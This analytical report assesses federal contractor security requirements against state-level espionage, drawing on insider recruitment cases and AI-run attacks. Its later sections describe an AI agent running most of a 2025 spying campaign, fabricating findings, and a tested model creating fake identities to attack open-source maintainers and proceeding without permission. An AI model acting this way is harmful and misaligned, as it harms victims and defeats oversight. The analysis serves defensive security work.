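Chip substitution may still be rare, because a state often has an easier option. The task force noted that an attacker who obtains a weapon's design information and finds an existing flaw can skip the expensive and risky work of planting one. Exercises by all three military services had shown that this works. The design files that SP 800-172 protects are therefore valuable to a Tier VI state because they can reveal such flaws.

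### The Twitter recruits

In November 2019, the US Justice Department charged two former Twitter employees with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, had managed the company's partnerships with media figures in the Middle East and North Africa. According to evidence at his trial, a Saudi official gave him a luxury watch and paid $200,000 into a Lebanese bank account in his father's name, and Abouammo looked up private details of accounts that interested the Saudis. He valued the watch at $42,000 when he tried to sell it. A jury convicted him in August 2022, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

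Ali Alzabarah was a Twitter engineer who helped keep the site running. Prosecutors said he looked up the data of more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015, including at least 33 that Saudi police had asked Twitter about. The data included email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can help identify an anonymous critic. Twitter put him on leave in early December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day, so he has not stood trial on the charges against him. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about him in late 2015.

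Recruiting employees is a Tier VI method, yet the Defense Science Board did not count Saudi Arabia among the top-tier states. Abouammo's handlers spent $242,000 on him, including a watch. The billions of dollars that the Board associated with the top tiers may be needed to run many such operations alongside technical ones, but a much poorer state can afford a single recruit.

### What the requirements take for granted

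Ross and Pillitteri's 2025 draft of Revision 3 includes several requirements that bear on these two cases. For each one, the table gives the effects they listed and the assumption the requirement depends on.

| Requirement | Listed effects | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Component authenticity | Preclude, expose | A false part differs from a genuine one in a way the buyer can check |
| Inspection for tampering | Expose | The inspector knows where to look and what a clean machine looks like |
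| Control of components entering and leaving the building | Preclude | The person approving a delivery can tell that it is safe |
| Intrusion alarms and cameras | Expose | The attacker has to enter the building |
| Citizenship checks | Preclude | Foreign states will not recruit citizens |
| Dual authorization | Preclude, impede | The spy needs a restricted action, and the second person is honest |
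| Monitoring accounts for unusual use | Expose | Spying looks different from ordinary work |

A rule against counterfeits would not have kept out the typewriters, which were genuine IBM machines with a few altered parts. The inspection requirement fits this case better. Its reasons to inspect include a change in packaging and a return from travel to a high-risk place. But a government technician with X-ray equipment inspected the embassy's typewriters in 1978 and looked in the wrong place. A contractor's staff would probably do worse, since they have no X-rays of a clean machine for comparison.

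Showing that nobody has opened a package is easier than finding what someone put inside it. For the 1984 shipment, NSA sealed the new equipment in bags that the Soviets could not copy, put microscopic marks on the staples, and fitted the trailers with light sensors that recorded when a door opened. A contractor could use simpler seals on laptops that travel abroad, if staff understand them. In the spring of 1984, an NSA chemist visited a Navy ship where the man in charge of the cipher keys praised the agency's plastic bags as good for storing fish bait. He had also taken all the keys out of their tamper-proof canister, although he was supposed to remove only one day's key at a time.

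A company can also avoid being singled out by buying anonymously. The Soviets could target the embassy's typewriters because they knew which shipments were going there. The 2017 task force recommended blind buys, in which the seller does not know who the real customer is, as one way to make supply chain attacks harder. A small firm that buys its laptops from an ordinary shop gives a foreign service no shipment to intercept, although a batch corrupted at the factory could still reach it. None of the draft's five supply chain requirements calls for blind buying.

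The physical requirements would have done little to keep the implants out, because the typewriters arrived as approved deliveries. Records of those deliveries would have helped afterwards, but the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years, and the FBI could not establish when the sixteen machines had arrived, where they had stood or who had used them. As a result, nobody could measure the damage. The draft requires contractors to keep records of components that enter and leave, which would let investigators work out what a spy could have read.

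Isolation would not have stopped the implants either, because they did not use a network. The draft has no requirement to check for radio signals leaving a building. But the Soviets could receive those signals at a listening post beside the embassy because the embassy was in their own capital. Near an American factory, foreign agents would have to keep a receiver within range for years without the FBI noticing. A false chip that sent its data through the company's network instead would face the same isolation and firewall rules as the Orion backdoor. A contractor in the United States is therefore less exposed to such implants than the embassy was, except when its equipment or staff go abroad.

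The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 included requirements for enhanced screening of people with access to CUI and for protecting systems if damaging information about any of those people emerged. Of these two, CMMC Level 3 includes only the requirement to protect systems. Ross and Pillitteri withdrew both from the draft, reasoning that the basic layer already covered them, and added requirements for signed access agreements and citizenship checks.

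Better screening when Twitter hired the two men would probably have found nothing, because the Saudis approached them later. A private employer can check criminal records and past jobs, but it cannot see a relative's bank account in Lebanon. A citizenship rule would have kept out Alzabarah, a Saudi, but not Abouammo, an American who looked up far fewer accounts. The 2017 task force regarded nationality as a poor basis for trust because it does not guarantee how someone will behave.

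Prosecutors said that neither man's job required him to see users' private data. If so, the most useful safeguard would have been the rule in SP 800-171 that people get only the access their work requires, which is part of the basic layer. Monitoring could also have caught Alzabarah, an engineer who opened thousands of accounts over six months, because that activity is easy to spot when someone compares it with his duties. Abouammo would have been harder to spot because he looked up far fewer accounts and his job gave him reasons to take an interest in prominent users.

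This problem is harder for contractors. An engineer who works on a missile has to open its design files every day, so a recruited engineer can read them without doing anything unusual. Monitoring may catch someone who copies a whole project at once or opens files from another team, but it will not catch someone who photographs a few pages a day with a phone.

Ross and Pillitteri wrote the dual authorization requirement partly with insiders in mind, and they advise rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. The draft has five such requirements, which cover privileged commands, system changes, audit records, the wiping of storage media and the deletion of backups. These mostly restrict administrators. They would make it difficult for one recruited administrator to turn off monitoring or erase evidence, but they do not stop an engineer from reading design files. An agency can require dual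 authorization for other actions too, and requiring it for the export of a complete set of design files would help most against theft.

### Government intelligence or a higher price

The Defense Science Board said defenders cannot mitigate a Tier V or VI threat without better intelligence on the adversary. Both cases support that view. An allied service's warning led NSA to the typewriters, and Twitter reportedly learned about Alzabarah from intelligence officials. A private firm does not have agents in foreign capitals, and it cannot search for a device it has no reason to suspect exists.

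SP 800-172 asks contractors to take part in sharing threat information, and the draft mentions a Pentagon programme for defence companies, but the requirement cannot oblige the government to tell contractors anything. Such sharing works well for the internet address of a hacker's server, which the government can send to thousands of firms at once. A warning about a hardware implant is more sensitive. In 1984, the officials running GUNMAN hid its purpose from most of the embassy staff, partly so that the Soviets would not learn of the search and interfere. A contractor in the same position might go on using a compromised machine for months while the government prepared its response.

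Supporters of dual authorization and isolation can reply that these measures work without a warning. Suppose a recruiter has a 50% chance of winning over anyone he approaches, and everyone who refuses reports him. If he needs one recruit, he succeeds half the time. If he needs two, he succeeds a quarter of the time, and there is a 75% chance that someone reports him. The real odds are unknown and probably vary a lot, and many people who refuse may say nothing. The Saudis also recruited two people at Twitter within about a year, although they held different jobs and could not have approved each other's work. Still, requiring a second approval means the recruiter must win over another person and risk exposure again.

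Government intelligence is the best way to discover a particular operation, especially one that uses hardware. Dual authorization and isolation make every operation more difficult, including those that no intelligence service knows about. A contractor controls only those two measures, so it should fund them first. But a state that wants one company's files badly enough can still carry out the more difficult operation.

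### Why scale matters

The Defense Science Board conceded that almost any single target would fall to Tier VI methods in time. If so, the limit is how many such operations a state can run at once, and GUNMAN gives a rough idea of it. The Soviets controlled the customs posts and the streets around the embassy, and they went through five versions of the implant in about eight years. Yet investigators found only thirteen altered typewriters in Moscow, roughly one in twenty of the 250 or so that NSA estimated the embassy needed. The Soviets may have chosen the machines that mattered most, so the low number does not mean that they learned little.

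Making each operation take more resources protects the defence industry as a whole better than it protects any one company with CUI from a critical program. A prime contractor and several suppliers may also hold copies of the same files. If only one of them adopts dual authorization, a recruiter can approach insiders at the others.

SP 800-172 therefore does not withstand Tier VI adversaries. A recruited engineer with a legitimate reason to read the files could defeat all the requirements without breaking any technical safeguard, and a well-made hardware implant would probably pass every check a contractor can afford. The requirements work better against a recruited administrator, who has to get past a second person and the monitoring team, and against implants that need the company's own network to send out data. CMMC Level 3 gives less protection here than the full publication, mainly because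 it omits dual authorization, which leaves a corrupt administrator with fewer obstacles. The two cases are consistent with the Defense Science Board's decision to rely on deterrence at this level.

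## The espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent in 2025

Soviet technicians had to open each embassy typewriter by hand, and the intruders at MITRE had to study its network before they could move through it, so the number of skilled people limited how many targets an attacker could handle. In September 2025, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, detected a spying campaign in which an AI agent did most of this work. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task without a person directing each step. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002.

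### What the agent did and what people decided

The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group ran Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, inside its own framework. The framework divided each attack into small tasks, gave them to several copies of the agent, and recorded the results, so it could pursue several targets at once and resume a campaign days later.

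Anthropic gave two examples of how the group divided work between people and the AI agent. In the first, the agent spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit, breaking in and looking around inside. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the second, the agent spent two to six hours logging in to a database with stolen credentials, creating an account so that it could return, copying the contents and sorting them by intelligence value. A person spent five to twenty minutes choosing what to keep.

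People also picked the targets and decided whether the agent could use stolen credentials to move further into a network. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

The agent often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. Some of the credentials it reported did not work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were already public. The operators had to check all of its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Checking also used up some of the time the agent saved.

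### How far to trust the account

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, traces such as server addresses that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their networks. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher in Britain, told CyberScoop that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things", and criticised the account for leaving outsiders little to verify. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant who rated the account "90% Flex 10% Value".

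Anthropic said it had notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. Its later study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), reported that the group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system popular with security testers. The study matched the group's activity to 30 techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists addresses and domains that attackers used in several later operations. These details address the critics' objection for those operations, but they do not help verify the 2025 campaign.

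The 80 to 90% figure deserves some caution even if the rest of the account is right. Anthropic based it on the number, speed and pattern of requests to Claude. The company could see the agent's work in detail, but not what the operators did elsewhere, such as preparing the framework, discussing targets or using other tools. The agent's share of the whole operation was therefore probably lower. There is better evidence that the agent worked without step-by-step direction, because at peak it made several requests per second, faster than any person could type or read.

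### Tier II methods, a state behind them

The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. It did its own programming mostly to connect these tools to the agent. Running other people's tools is a Tier I method, and writing new ones for known flaws is Tier II.

Tier II describes the method better than Tier III, though one detail might fit the higher tier. The flaw in Anthropic's first example was a server-side request forgery, which lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. Security testers know this type of flaw well, but Anthropic did not say whether this particular one was already public. If it was an unnoticed mistake in the target's own web application, the agent discovered a new vulnerability, which strictly counts as Tier III. However, testers routinely find such mistakes, and a flaw in one organisation's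 application does not give access to thousands of other networks, as the Ivanti zero-days did.

The actor ranks higher because the Defense Science Board placed China at Tiers V and VI and expected such states to use the simplest method that works. The group also seems to have passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions, which suggests a larger organisation. Guru and colleagues gave the group 100 out of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale. Several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques. The risk score partly measures how much the AI contributed to the harm, so it cannot be converted into a tier.

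### The operations of 2026

The later operations that Anthropic described ran from December 2025 to August 2026. For each operation, the table gives the highest tier of method that Anthropic's account supports.

| Who | Reach | Highest tier of method |
|---|---|---|
| Russian state espionage group (GTG-20006) | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | III: found new flaws in camera streaming services |
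| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates (GTG-10007) | About 50 organisations | III or IV: found unknown flaws in a major security product |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group (GTG-50014) | About 200 customers of one software provider and thousands of another's | II: mostly stolen credentials |
| One French-speaking political activist (GTG-50029) | 42 organisations, with access to at least 14 | III: used an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common website program |

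The method Anthropic documented in 2025 had therefore spread within a year from a state-sponsored group to criminals and an individual. Some of them used PentAGI, a free framework that provides much of what GTG-1002 had built. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not Anthropic's most capable models.

The Russian operation is the closest to a theft of CUI. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the SVR hackers behind the SolarWinds campaign. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out the system's design, parts list and suppliers, and found details of an unannounced product. In 2026 its main way in was to trick people into approving a login, whereas in 2020 the SVR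 had entered its victims' networks through a corrupted update, a Tier V method.

All four accounts come from Anthropic, which can see only how people use its own models. Outside evidence supports part of the Russian case. In July 2026, Microsoft described the same method, in which the hackers took over companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to pages carrying malware. The four cases are the most notable ones Anthropic found, so they do not represent ordinary misuse.

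Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most still used the model to prepare for attacks, most commonly by developing malware and other tools, which 69% of the accounts did. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, as GTG-1002 had.

The proportion of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the increase. Anthropic also devised the risk scale and included only accounts for which it had enough detail. But the shift from writing malware toward exploring networks and extracting data fits the later cases.

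### Can scale still show an attacker's rank?

If people did 10 to 20% of the work, as estimated, an attack that used to take 100 hours of skilled work would now take 10 to 20, and the same team could run roughly five to ten times as many. The times in Anthropic's two examples suggest an even larger effect. At the middle of each range, a person spent about 6 minutes on two and a half hours of the agent's work, or 12 minutes on four hours, so one person could in theory supervise around 20 operations at once. Choosing targets and checking false claims would reduce that number considerably.

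The Defense Science Board separates some of its tiers by scale. Tier IV actors work in larger teams than those in Tier III, and Tier VI actors differ from those in Tier V by running many full-spectrum operations at once.

The first distinction no longer works well. One activist gained access to 14 organisations in a campaign that lasted about a month and used AI models through stolen access keys. He also built a search engine that combined his stolen records with tens of millions of rows from older breaches. In 2013, an investigator who saw only these results would reasonably have assumed that a team was responsible.

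The second distinction holds up better, because full-spectrum operations also need people in particular places. An AI agent cannot intercept a shipment at customs, and an intelligence service that wants to bribe an engineer still has to arrange a meeting or move money without attracting attention. GTG-1002 attacked about 30 targets, but Anthropic described no recruited insider or physical access. To place an attacker in Tier VI, an investigator would therefore have to see several operations that combined hacking with other forms of espionage, since the number of simultaneous intrusions is no longer a sign of that tier.

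Anthropic went further and concluded that the main difference between state and criminal attackers was now intent, not sophistication. As CyberScoop put it, AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage. This seems too strong. The Russian group maintained malware for Windows, Android and iPhones, and took over hotel Wi-Fi companies to reach particular guests, while one of the ShinyHunters affiliates left his server address and several access tokens exposed. AI has narrowed the gap in how much work attackers can do, but some are still much better at avoiding mistakes.

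Investigators also cannot use an attacker's intent in place of scale to assign a tier, because the Board treated intent as separate from capability. A patriotic amateur and an intelligence service may want the same missile designs. Investigators can still assign a tier to the method by checking whether the flaw it exploited was already public, but the amount of work involved is now weaker evidence of the attacker's tier.

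### Safeguards that do not depend on speed

Suppose a group like GTG-1002 attacks a contractor that holds CUI. Its AI agent finds a flaw in an internet-facing server, breaks in and starts looking for credentials and other machines. Some of the enhanced requirements would work equally well against a fast or slow intruder, while others help only if somebody reacts in time.

Isolation is in the first group. An agent can quickly find every route out of the machine it controls, but isolation limits which routes exist. If the public-facing server could not reach the zone holding the design files, the agent would have to break into another machine first.

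Speed makes careless isolation more dangerous. In one of the 2025 intrusions, the agent mapped the victim's whole network across several address ranges and picked out its most valuable systems. Firewall rules tend to accumulate exceptions, such as a temporary connection that nobody removed. A person exploring by hand might miss one, but an agent that tests everything probably will not. A contractor therefore needs to check its own zones just as thoroughly. If it relies only on the yearly penetration test of CMMC Level 3, a forgotten exception could stay open for most of a year.

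Strong authentication also works regardless of an attack's speed, but it depends on where the company keeps its secrets. The version of CMMC in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires machines to authenticate each other cryptographically where possible. The method must resist replay, so an intruder cannot record one login and reuse it. This would make many stolen passwords useless. But GTG-1002's agent also collected authentication certificates from configuration files. If a server's certificate and secret key are in an ordinary file, anyone who copies them can impersonate the server. Keeping the key in a chip that does not release it would prevent this, though the Level 3 requirement does not mention such chips.

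The Russian group got around authentication with device code phishing, in which the attacker starts to log in to a cloud service and gets a short code meant for devices without a keyboard. The attacker persuades the victim to enter this code on the genuine login page, which approves the attacker's session, often after the victim has given a second proof of identity. Level 3 allows access only from equipment that the organisation owns, provides or issues. This should stop the session if the company also applies the rule to its cloud email. The group sometimes registered its own devices in the victim's system afterwards, so the company would also need to watch for new registrations.

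### Decoys against a tireless searcher

Decoys are better suited to catching an AI agent than to catching the patient human intruder at MITRE. GTG-1002's agent systematically tested the credentials it found against databases, internal services and logging systems. A contractor could leave a fake password in a configuration file and set an alarm to go off when anyone uses it. An agent that tests every credential it finds would probably set off the alarm.

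Decoys could also exploit the agent's errors. NIST's 2025 draft recommends deception, including misleading intruders about the value and authenticity of what they steal. GTG-1002's operators already had to check for credentials the agent had invented, and convincing fake files and accounts would give them more to check. Attackers will adapt, for example by telling the agent to avoid anything that looks too easy, but the agent would then probably miss some real credentials.

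An alarm is useful only if it prompts a response before the attacker finishes. A system can automatically disconnect any machine that uses a decoy password, with little risk of interrupting legitimate work. Combining decoys with automatic disconnection seems to be the best defence in SP 800-172 against a fast intruder who has already got in, but CMMC Level 3 does not require decoys.

Threat indicators, which Level 3 contractors must use to guide their search for intruders, have also become less effective. The Russian group had agents monitor whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until that product no longer detected it. A contractor that relied on a list of known malicious files would always be looking for the previous version.

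### A 24-hour team and a three-hour intrusion

The two examples from 2025 add up to between three and ten hours from first scan to stolen database, plus any time the agent spent waiting for a person's approval. Some of the criminals in 2026 were at the fast end of that range, including one who went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate, whose agents did nearly all the work, collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours.

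CMMC Level 3 gives the incident response team 24 hours to deploy. An intruder who needs three hours could finish the theft long before that deadline, so the team could only investigate and clean up.

The round-the-clock security operations centre has a better chance of stopping an intrusion, but Level 3 does not specify how quickly on-call staff must respond to an alarm or whether they may disconnect a server without asking a manager. An analyst who wakes up, logs in and disconnects the server within half an hour could stop most three-hour intrusions, but not if they have to wait until morning for permission.

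Level 3 requires contractors to have automated means of detecting misconfigured or unauthorised components, which they must then remove or quarantine. But an intruder with a stolen account on an approved server uses neither kind of component. The advanced analytics requirement is for tools that support analysts, so a person still has to make the decision. Anthropic has urged security teams to use AI in monitoring centres and incident response. Level 3 allows this, and a small contractor with one analyst on call would benefit most.

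The requirements in SP 800-172 should usually protect a company against known attack methods run at machine speed, as long as it strictly isolates its CUI and keeps its credentials out of attackers' reach. A company that meets Level 3 with loosely isolated zones and relies on its staff to catch intruders would probably lose its files to an attack like those of 2026.

A defense that usually works is also less reassuring when there are more attacks. If a company stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, its chance of at least one breach is about 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. Real attempts are not independent, because a route closed by isolation stays closed however often someone tries it, but every new server, employee or firewall exception gives the next attempt a fresh chance. The increase in attacks threatens small suppliers most. Many may have escaped attention because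 breaking into them was not worth a week of a skilled person's time, and an agent can now do much of that work in an afternoon.

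## AI models that discover new vulnerabilities

Most of the AI-run attacks of 2025 and 2026 relied on stolen passwords and flaws that were already public. The ability to discover new flaws separates Tiers III and IV from the tiers below, and by late 2026 the strongest AI models had it.

After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit and move through the network undetected to steal files. Attackers at the top of the Defense Science Board's scale can also plant flaws in products.

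| Ability | Closest tier | Best AI models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find an unknown flaw | III and IV | Do it routinely when they can read the source code |
| Turn a flaw into a working exploit | II if the flaw is public, IV if it is new | Often succeed, including against some well-protected software |
| Run a whole operation unnoticed | IV and above | Can take over small test networks that nobody defends; much less reliable at hiding |
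| Create a vulnerability in a product | V | Have tried it in simulations; no publicly known success |

### Finding flaws

AI systems could already find some new vulnerabilities in 2025. In July, Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found a flaw in SQLite, a very common database program, that only attackers had known about. In August, systems competing in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

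The number of vulnerabilities found by AI models grew quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could search important software for flaws before attackers did. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* (2026), the project reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly its first month. By then, reviewers had confirmed 1,726 of the findings in open-source projects and rated 1,094 of them as high or critical, so the initial severity ratings were too high for more than a third of the confirmed flaws.

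Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in the public register of vulnerabilities for June 2026 as for any month before Mythos Preview. But many organisations had started searching hard for flaws at the same time, so the increase does not measure how much better the new model was. Epoch AI considered the size of the practical advance unclear, partly because models already scored near the maximum on the available tests of finding flaws in source code.

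Anthropic released a stronger version, Mythos 5.2, in November. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test. Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Some of these vulnerabilities may have been in the models' training data, so rediscovering them is weaker evidence than finding unreported ones.

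Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, includes a test that is closer to real discovery. Anthropic gave the model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with fully patched software and no hints about where to look. Anthropic chose starting points where it knew some input would crash the program, which made success more likely. Mythos 5.1 caused at least a memory error in 78.7% of its trials. The cheaper Opus 5 did so in 79.4%, and Anthropic lets every user search source code for flaws with it. The public can therefore buy the ability that the Defense Science Board used to distinguish its middle tiers, at least for software with public source code.

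Most commercial products, including VPN devices like the one at MITRE, ship as compiled programs that people cannot easily read. Anthropic blocks its public models from searching compiled programs for flaws, because attackers need this ability more often than defenders do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which models had to work out how 262 compiled programs functioned. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved 99.2% of them within four tries each. Keeping source code secret therefore protects a product much less than it used to.

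### From a flaw to a working exploit

Making a program crash is much easier than taking control of it. In the test with 830 starting points, Mythos 5.1 reached the top grade, which means control over what the program does next, on 17 targets, or about 2%. Mythos 5 did so on 13 and Opus 5 on 4, so models that are nearly equal at finding flaws can differ a lot at exploiting them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have tested exploitation in several other ways, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security firm Irregular, reports further results. Several of the tests involve a sandbox, which confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over cannot reach the rest of the computer.

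| Test | What the model started with | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Crashes that an earlier model had found; no browser sandbox | Mythos 5.1 | Full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts |
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code, with their patches | Mythos 5.1 | Full exploit in 222 of 410 attempts |
| Sandbox Bench | Source code of 22 targets; all but one of the flaws were zero-days | GPT-6 Astra | 10 of 22 solved |
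| FrontierCyber | Current real software and hardware, with no planted flaws | GPT-6 Astra | 86 of 226 solved |
| Well-protected browser | Source code and a goal | GPT-6 Astra | Working exploit after 29 hours, adapted to the official release in 12 more |
| Well-protected operating system | Source code and a goal | GPT-6 Astra | Full control from an ordinary account within 12 hours |

The 98% on Firefox is the most impressive figure, but it comes from the easiest test, because Anthropic supplied the crashes and left out the sandbox. Models can also score higher on older flaws by remembering them from training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw OpenAI had given it and used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra again did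 much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two zero-days that it had found during the test.

The browser and the operating system are the best evidence for a Tier IV method. OpenAI's experts monitored the model for safety and checked its results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. The first browser exploit worked only against a version without some of the usual protections. When the experts noticed this, they asked the model to adapt the exploit to the official release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), opening a single HTML file in the browser then ran the attacker's commands on the computer. An attacker with such an exploit would only need an engineer to click a link.

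These successes were against targets that OpenAI picked, so they do not give a success rate. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework, which it defines partly as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention.

Irregular's results support a slightly more modest view. Astra solved 63% of the easy FrontierCyber challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The difficulty labels are only predictions, which may explain why it scored better on hard challenges than on medium ones. It solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Anthropic also wrote that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability" from its own model, Mythos 5.1.

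These judgements may be compatible. OpenAI ran Astra for more than a day on a single target, and the targets OpenAI calls "well-protected" may be less secure than those Irregular calls "fully hardened". On this evidence, the best models can use Tier IV methods against some strong targets, but not reliably against the strongest.

The Defense Science Board described new exploits as the work of well-funded professional teams. Astra took 41 hours to develop an exploit for the browser and less than 12 hours to develop one for the operating system, with a few experts watching. Irregular also estimated that each success would cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol if both models had the same price per token. If costs keep falling at this rate, attackers below Tier IV will soon be able to use Tier IV methods.

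AI also speeds up attacks on known vulnerabilities. A patch shows which code changed, and an attacker can work backwards from that to the flaw. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos crashed the computer using 18 of 21 flaws in the operating system's kernel and built eight working exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. It also built eight exploits from 18 Firefox patches. UNC5221 probably worked backwards from an Ivanti patch in 2025. Exploiting known flaws this way is still a Tier II method, but a company that takes a month to install patches is now much more exposed to it.

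### Running an operation unnoticed

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test AI models on whole attacks. The attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the network, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second network, which no earlier model had done, in 3 of 10. Opus 5 finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, according to a July 2026 AISI result quoted by the blogger onyxdigital in *It was in the system card*.

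Each Opus 5 attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text by which AI companies charge. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives list prices of $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. At those prices, an attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost between $800 and $4,000, probably nearer the lower figure because agents read far more than they write. Eight in ten attempts succeeded, so each completed attack would cost between $1,000 and $5,000.

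A specialist who charged $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the same 20 hours, so the agent is not dramatically cheaper for an attacker who pays for it. The French-speaking activist of 2026 used stolen access keys instead of paying. The bigger change is that an attacker no longer has to find and trust a specialist, and can start 50 attacks on the same day.

The networks in these tests were also easy to attack. The attacker was already inside, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that there were no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts. AISI concluded only that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access. Some small defence suppliers probably fit that description, but a contractor that meets CMMC Level 3 should not, because it has a 24-hour monitoring team.

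AI models seem to have improved least at evading detection. Irregular gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, short tasks in three areas. Astra succeeded every time in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but it evaded detection only 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, Astra averaged 59% on Irregular's longer attack scenarios, up from 27%.

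GTG-1002's AI agents attacked real networks in 2025, and in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, agents taking a hacking test compromised a third party's systems. But the Chinese groups that used one of the backdoors found at MITRE went unnoticed for more than a year on average. Tests that last a few hours or days can't measure how well a model could stay hidden for that long, so this remains an open question.

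### Creating vulnerabilities

Finding flaws in other people's software does not by itself put a model at Tier V, where attackers insert flaws. For a model that programs well, writing a hidden flaw is easier than getting the altered code into a product and keeping its makers from noticing, as the SVR did for months at SolarWinds.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* drew attention to a result in OpenAI's system card. In simulations by independent testers, Astra tried to attack the volunteers who maintain open-source software, and it created fake identities to do so. It sometimes asked for permission and then carried on without getting it. Somebody also used fake identities to gain control of XZ Utils, fooling its maintainer for two years under the name Jia Tan. The simulations show that Astra will attempt such an attack under some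 conditions, but fooling a real maintainer for that long is much harder, and no model is known to have done it.

Better vulnerability discovery helps attackers with one step, the initial break-in. The SVR had to break into SolarWinds before it could tamper with Orion, and a model that finds zero-days could reduce the work such a break-in takes. Tier V methods would then be somewhat easier to use, especially against small software makers with weak security. The evidence does not show any model near Tier VI, which still requires people on site.

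### Who can use these models

Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards that block penetration testing and exploit writing. Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gave attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8. Unvetted business customers can still have Mythos scan their code. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that a user who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less chance to steer the model toward an attack.

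OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It first gave a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity functions, and planned to extend access next through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defenders.

These limits work only if the safeguards withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards forbid. In OpenAI's test with cyber jailbreaks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate monitoring systems add further protection. Anthropic considers its own safeguards extremely difficult to break, "though not impossible".

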